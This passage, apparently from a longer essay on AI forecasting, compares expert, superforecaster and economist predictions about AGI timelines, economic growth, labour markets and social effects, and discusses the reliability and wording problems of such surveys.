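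In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

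The condition makes the forecast later than it first appears. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Erdil is more cautious than Kokotajlo in their conversation, but his median is much earlier than the panel's.

Older surveys gave even later dates for some milestones. For AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that this was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Over the same period, the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so survey dates are a poor basis for planning around any particular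 decade.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel would judge it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
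| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The expert panel also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would resemble a "technology of the century", such as electricity. They gave another 35% to the two levels above that, which start with developments like farming and the Industrial Revolution. The panel therefore sees roughly a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2040, though it expects AGI, as defined in the survey, to take longer.

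### Extreme ability and ordinary growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and people from AI companies and policy organisations between October 2025 and February 2026. To separate AI's abilities from its effects, they described three possible levels of AI ability in 2030 and asked for economic forecasts under each. The final sample had 69 economists and 52 people from the other groups.

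In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, outperform every freelance software engineer and write a prize-winning book, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts for the United States were:

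| | Around 2025 | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults who have a job or are looking for one | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Care and service jobs, share of the labour force | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| White-collar jobs, share of the labour force | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Industrial and skilled-trade jobs, share of the labour force | 13% | 11% | 8% |

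Growth of 3.5% is far below the 19% at which Christiano's slow takeoff begins. The share of adults in the labour force would fall sharply, but Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI. They also report that the economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from about 71%. Most adults would still work, many of them in familiar jobs, and the country would be richer and more unequal.

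These answers can be coherent, because the survey described what AI could do and noted that laws, customs or technical problems might delay its use. The economists most often mentioned slow diffusion and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories, and 2050 is only 20 years after the scenario's date.

But the rapid scenario removes many of the usual causes of delay. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, perfect AI adds little to output because two-thirds of the economy carries on as before. If machines could also do most physical work, and AI could help redesign factories, much less would hold the economy back. Growth would stay near 3.5% only if law, distrust or a preference for human workers kept AI out of most jobs for decades, even where it cost no more than a person. That is possible but a strong prediction about politics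 and culture. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, by contrast, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour.

There is also a lot of doubt around the medians. Karger and colleagues' combination of the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed about 8% by 2050, and more than a 10% chance that under 45% of adults would be in the labour force. Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive, so further breakthroughs in laboratories may do little to bring their forecasts closer together.

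Short-term forecasts are even more ordinary. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed in November expected growth to continue and most often expected the next recession in 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending was its most likely cause. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026) cites forecasts from large banks that the American economy will grow by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, the year Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Other economists are more worried. Hundreds signed a letter in July saying AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

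### Doubts about speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) sympathises with sceptics who accept that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle match any human ability. These sceptics think AI companies are heading towards self-improving AI and superintelligence, but more slowly than Kokotajlo expects. They also expect superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful than he does, and its effects on society to be more gradual.

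One of Williams's reasons for scepticism is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in history, due within a few years, needs unusually good evidence. He does not think this or any other sceptical argument is decisive, and says the possibility that the sceptics are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Assuming that nothing unusual will happen has been a poor way to predict AI's abilities. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won gold that July. In its first surveys, in 2025, the expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about a 6% chance in any one year if the risk is spread evenly over 15 years, and AI had solved one by September 2026. In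 spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. By Naam's rough extension of METR's measure, the best models had passed that level by September.

Kokotajlo's record is better on AI's abilities than on society. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, says Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. Two of the exceptions, American limits on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, happened earlier than he predicted. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. His success is some evidence that he understands AI unusually well, but many people made predictions in 2021, and those who did badly are less likely to be famous now.

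These records support the people who expect fast progress in AI, but provide much less evidence about the accuracy of their social forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that too few of the field's forecasts have been resolved to show whose probabilities are reliable. The economists' forecasts for 2050 will take decades to check.

The results also depend on who responds. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had selected for being well known. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference, but could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between experts from different fields, so respondents' professions may matter less than who agrees to take part.

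Surveys can also mislead through their wording. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid AI progress a 23% chance. It had asked experts what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality in 2030. An expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose it would answer 23%, whatever chance they themselves gave rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

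### Few questions about ordinary life

Forecasters have said much more about AI's abilities and economic output than about how people will live. In the spring 2026 survey, 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The panel had earlier predicted that 30% of adults would use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2040, up from 6%. These results are compatible with Altman's prediction that people will still love their families, but they suggest that personal life may change more than he implies.

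According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert on the panel expected that if AI progress is rapid, Americans will live to 95 on average by 2100, compared with 85 if it is slow, and economic growth in rich countries will reach 5% a year by 2050. Yet forecasters expected people's average rating of their own lives to rise only slightly, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. A steady rating would not show that life had stayed recognisable, because the average barely moved during the COVID-19 pandemic, when daily life in many countries changed drastically.

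The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University asked experts how AI might affect people's ability to cope with change. It collected written answers from a nonrandom sample and calls the exercise non-scientific, so the answers can help identify possible concerns, but not estimate how many experts share them.

Human control is even harder to measure in a survey. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two ways of losing it. The median expert gives a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A question about authoritarianism leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear,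 because people could lose their influence while free elections continued.
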